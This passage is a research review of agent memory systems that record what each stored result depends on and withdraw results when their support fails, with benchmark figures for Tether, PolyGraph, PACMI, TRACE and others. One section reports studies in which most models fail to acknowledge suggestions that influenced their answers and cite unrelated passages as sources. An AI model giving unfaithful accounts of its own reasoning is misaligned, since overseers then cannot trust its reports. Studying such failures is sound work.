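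With Tether, the agent made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. It rechecked nearly every item that had lost support and few of the others. Withdrawing every earlier result after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether. FALLOUT favours this cruder method because its failures come late and close together. If failures kept arriving, an agent using the method would check nearly everything.

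A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems, like mem0. A-Mem keeps the original messages as linked notes, and the notes it supplied nearly always mentioned the failed part. The agent treated them as background and usually checked anyway. Graphiti marks a fact as outdated when a newer fact contradicts it, but revoking a key doesn't contradict a statement that a library passed. In a separate set of 20 worlds, the researchers told agents to publish anything that memory showed as passing. The agents published 37% of the failing items with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

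The links don't help when the item itself has failed. Tether's agent published 2.2% of failed items, compared with 1.2% for the memory that stores facts separately. In all 11 of Tether's cases, the user had mentioned the failure while asking for something else, and the model writing the notes had left the old result in place. Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the results that were still sound, because a newer version of some part existed. The agent then has to make an unnecessary check every time it needs one of those results.

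### When the reasons arrive separately

In the main test, the user always stated what an item depended on during the same session where the agent checked it. The 20-world set included cases where the statement and the check happened in different sessions.

| When the user stated what the item rests on | Links recorded | Failing items published |
|---|---|---|
| In the session that checked it | 100% | 0.6% |
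| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

When the statement came first, the model had to find it among the records retrieved for the new session. It recorded all 274 links whose statement was retrieved and none of the 52 whose statement wasn't. When the statement came afterwards, the model had to add a link to an existing result, and it did this for 162 of the 236 results it had in view. Its instructions were to update a record when a session changed that record's standing, and new information about what a record depends on doesn't obviously change its standing.

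When the recorded chain was complete, the agent published one failing item in 370. When a link was missing, it published 40 out of 81. Longer chains are more likely to be missing a link. If each link is missing with probability *p*, a chain of *d* links is broken with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. At 10% per link, a three-link chain is broken with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Even when statements and checks were apart, Tether was much safer than the memory of separate facts, with which the agent published about 60% of the failing items. The 22.1% figure comes from only a few worlds. With A-Mem and Graphiti, the agent published at most 3%, but it had to check nearly everything to do so. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must avoid even one bad release should still check everything if its links may be incomplete.

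A weaker model also writes worse records. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the notes and acted on them, Tether's agent published 30% of the items with a failure further up the chain, compared with 78% for separate facts. It published 24% of the items that had themselves failed, which was worse than the 9% for separate facts. In all these cases, Tether had not withdrawn the result because the model had left either a link or a failure out of its records.

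### Receipts for a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores claims as connections between named things, such as a drug and the protein it blocks. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had Claude Sonnet build one from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of which journals had really retracted. The graph contained:

- 2,784 claims taken from the abstracts
- 165 merges, which are decisions that two names refer to the same thing
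- 21,373 further connections that follow from the claims and merges by fixed rules
- 59 summaries of groups of related things

When a source proves unreliable, existing systems usually delete only the claims taken directly from it. Choudhary tested this approach with 300 searches for medical subject headings, counting a search as contaminated if its top ten results included anything that no longer had enough support. Deleting the claims taken from retracted papers lowered the share of contaminated searches only from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the contamination came from connections and summaries derived from those claims.

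Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, therefore makes the model write a support label whenever it creates an item. As in de Kleer's system, the label lists sets of claims, each of which is supposed to be enough to support the item, so the item stays as long as at least one set is intact. Code can process all the labels in about 20 milliseconds without calling the model.

De Kleer's program built its labels from exact records of each deduction, but PolyGraph's labels are the model's own account of what it relied on, and that account may be wrong.

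### Removing the evidence and asking again

To audit a label, Choudhary removes the withdrawn evidence and shows the model its earlier conclusion with the remaining evidence. Choudhary then asks the model, in five separate attempts, whether it would still reach that conclusion. The item should stay if at least four answers are yes and go if at most one is. Two or three yes answers leave the case undecided.

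Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers is a noisy test, because the model makes somewhat different choices each time. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items, presumably because the system reused stored answers wherever the input was the same. A build that reused no answers would differ from the old one in thousands of places even if no paper had been retracted. Asking about one conclusion at a time, against fixed evidence, avoids most of this noise.

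According to this audit, relying on the labels cut the share of contaminated searches from 28.0% to 0.8%, and also deleting every summary that had used retracted evidence cut it to 0.4%. In both cases, the searches still found 99.9% of the relevant sound items. A cruder rule, which deleted everything with any retracted evidence behind it, removed all contamination but lowered the share of sound items found by up to 1.6 percentage points.

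### Why labels for whole summaries failed

The labels for merges were right more often than those for summaries. Suppose a summary has two sentences, one based on paper A and the other on paper B. The prompt asked what each sentence was based on, so the model would list {A} and {B}. The software would treat either set as enough to support the whole summary. If a journal retracted A, the software would keep both sentences because {B} was intact, even though the sentence based on A had lost its support.

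Choudhary tried two other formats. One asked only for sets that each supported the whole summary, and the other gave every sentence its own label. The table shows how often the labels agreed with the audit, excluding undecided cases. The right-hand column shows the results when Choudhary withdrew every claim that used one type of relation, as if that type had proved unreliable.

| Label | After the real retractions | After withdrawing a type of relation |
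|---|---|---|
| Merges | 13 of 19 (68%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Summaries, original format | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Summaries, sets that support the whole | 7 of 7 (100%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Single sentences | 61 of 61 (100%) | 106 of 121 (88%) |

Labels for whole summaries became accurate mainly because the model stopped listing alternatives, so the code deleted nearly every affected summary. Sentence labels were more useful because the code could remove only the invalidated sentences and keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries. They also led the model to write more and shorter sentences, 857 averaging seven words instead of 181 averaging 16.

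Every wrong label in the original summary format kept material that should have been removed. The rate of these errors is much less certain, because the groups contained only 7 to 29 items before Choudhary excluded the undecided ones. The two-in-three failure rate after the real retractions comes from just six summaries, four of which failed. Across ten further random deletions, 41% of 109 summary labels and 18% of 238 merge labels wrongly kept an item. When Claude Opus 5.5 built the graph, only 8% of the summary labels wrongly kept an item after the real retractions, but 50% did after a relation was withdrawn.

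The experiment also stored an error. The program that called the model received a usage-limit message, saved it as a valid answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two graphs came out empty, and one of them nearly became the comparison for the rebuilding test, where it would have greatly exaggerated the noise. A simple check for empty graphs caught the error. The audit would have missed it because it tests the model's reasoning, and the fault was in the stored answers.

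### What three other systems need to be told

The PACMI system is given all the dependency links in advance and only has to work out which old memories are replaced by new evidence. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 constructed cases with three questions each. For example, if a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, old restaurant suggestions should no longer guide current advice, but they remain correct answers to questions about the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, while the best alternative, which did not have the links, made 29.

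Most of that gain came from a step that checks the question for outdated assumptions. Turning off the spread of invalidation along the links raised errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the model could read five records at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway.

TRACE deals with an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. It needs a snapshot of what the agent knew when it left, a log of later changes, the source of each record, and proof of the agent's identity. It uses these to infer which old notes no longer apply, including those that no message has contradicted. For instance, if the team changes its destination, an earlier train recommendation becomes useless even if nobody mentions the train.

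*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested dependency tracking on the part of the STALE benchmark where changes affect a memory indirectly. Accuracy was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points higher than with the best of five alternatives, depending on the model. Dependency tracking gave no consistent benefit on another benchmark where the updates were explicit. CUPMEM, which works out the effects of each message when storing it, was more accurate than dependency tracking on a smaller sample (81% against 59%) but processed four times as much text.

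Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate noticing a change from repairing the stored value. Suppose an assistant keeps a list of a user's important contacts, defined as people the user has met at least a certain number of times recently, and the user then changes the definition. Let *m* be the share of changed values that the memory fails to notice, *r* the share it gets right after noticing and deriving them again, and *a* the share that turn out right even though it didn't notice. The overall share of right answers is

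(1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*.

A memory that never detected such a change (*m* = 1) was right 7.5% of the time. Another detected nearly every change but used the small model Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the new value, and was right only 6.7% of the time. When exact code calculated the values, nearly all were right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92% of these calculated values right across several kinds of change when it could read every relevant record.

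Repair also requires the original material. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) points out that if a memory keeps only the answer, nobody can apply a correction to the calculation that produced it. For example, a store can produce a new list of contacts only if it has kept the meeting records behind the old one.

The table summarises the division of work. Holdmem is the memory that Xu, Zhang and their co-authors built to test their benchmark.

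| System | What the model works out | What the system must be given |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | The links and the failures, from conversation | Explicit statements of both |
| PolyGraph | The evidence behind each item | Which source or type of claim has failed |
| PACMI | Which memories new evidence replaces | All the dependency links |
| TRACE | Which old notes later changes undermine | A snapshot, a log of changes, sources and proof of identity |
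| Holdmem | The new value, unless code calculates it | The user's definitions and records |

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Tether's model only has to copy relations that the user has stated. StateGraph, a related system, tries to infer unstated ones. For example, an assistant plans a meeting for three o'clock on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. If the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, the system has to infer that the meeting is affected. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model looks for possible links, then checks whether each conclusion would still hold without its premise. In 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, the initial search found only 62.5% of the true links. The same model proposes and verifies the links, so it may repeat its mistakes when checking them.

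A conclusion can also depend on the absence of a record. The list of important contacts depends on the meetings that put people on it, but also on nobody else having met the user often enough. When Holdmem tracked only the records its model had cited, it missed 17% of changed values after ordinary updates to the records and 32% after changes of definition. Most of the misses came from new records that belonged in the calculation, which the model could not have cited because they didn't exist yet.

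PolyGraph relies on the model to report what its own conclusions depended on, and models are often poor at this. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that included a user's suggested answer, then repeated each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but at most once in the four repeats. Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

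Training on the results of such tests helped four smaller models reach an average accuracy of 85% to 90% across influential and uninfluential suggestions, where guessing would give 50%. Citations have a similar weakness. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers pasted four words into passages otherwise unrelated to a claim. The basic model cited such a passage for the claim in 3% to 15% of cases, depending on the dataset.

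A model may not act on links even when they are complete and correct. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three small models from 2024 explicit lists of what each planned action depended on, then announced changes. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. Wang and colleagues also showed Tether's agent the records behind each result instead of having code withdraw the result. The agent then published 2.6% of the items with a failure further up the chain, compared with 0.3% when code handled withdrawal. So it seems safer to have a model write the links and leave the withdrawal to code.

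### Failures that nobody reports

All these systems respond only to reported changes. If a claim was false from the beginning and nobody finds out, the conclusions that depend on it remain in place, however good the links are. Many medical reviews were in this position before journals retracted the trials they had used.

The news can also arrive in a form the model doesn't recognise. The Tether researchers replayed 24 real security advisories for code libraries in the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent with separate facts published 62% of the items that rested on an affected version, and Tether's agent published none. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the model rarely worked out which stored versions were in the affected range. With either memory, the agent then published about two-thirds of the versions that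 the advisory covered directly. Tether's agent still published none of the items that rested on those versions, but only because the store already listed a newer version of each library. Without that precaution, it would have published 54% of those items.

### Knowledge in the model's weights

Deleting a retracted finding from a memory store doesn't remove it from a model that learned it in training. The model can reproduce the deleted information from its weights, and the agent can then write it into memory again, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call "backflow" in *Agentic Unlearning*. The new record has no link to the old one, so it looks like a fresh observation. A memory store can also bring back information that a model was trained to forget. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that giving six such models access to a memory store restored some of the information in five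 of them.

PolyGraph's audit has the same weakness. It tests whether the model would still reach a conclusion from the surviving evidence, but a model that retains information from the retracted paper may reach it even when that evidence no longer supports it. Choudhary expected models to accept fewer merges when their earlier conclusion was hidden, but they accepted more, apparently because they relied on how the names looked and on prior knowledge. A person could compare each item with the remaining papers, and the groups are small enough to make this practical, but nobody has done so.

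### Simulated histories

PolyGraph used real papers and retractions, though only 300 documents. The other systems were tested mostly on artificial conversations whose writers had decided in advance what depended on what. That makes scoring easy but removes one of the main difficulties of real records. Even in constructed cases, the right answer can be unclear. In *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of long synthetic case files, human annotators judged 13.2% of the items they reviewed ambiguous, mainly those where the failure of one claim affected later conclusions.

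Tether, PACMI and StateGraph also share a lead author and several co-authors, so their results are not fully independent support for the approach. FALLOUT probably understates the number of needless checks, because real software registries often contain several sound versions of the same part, and Tether withdraws a result whenever it finds a newer version.
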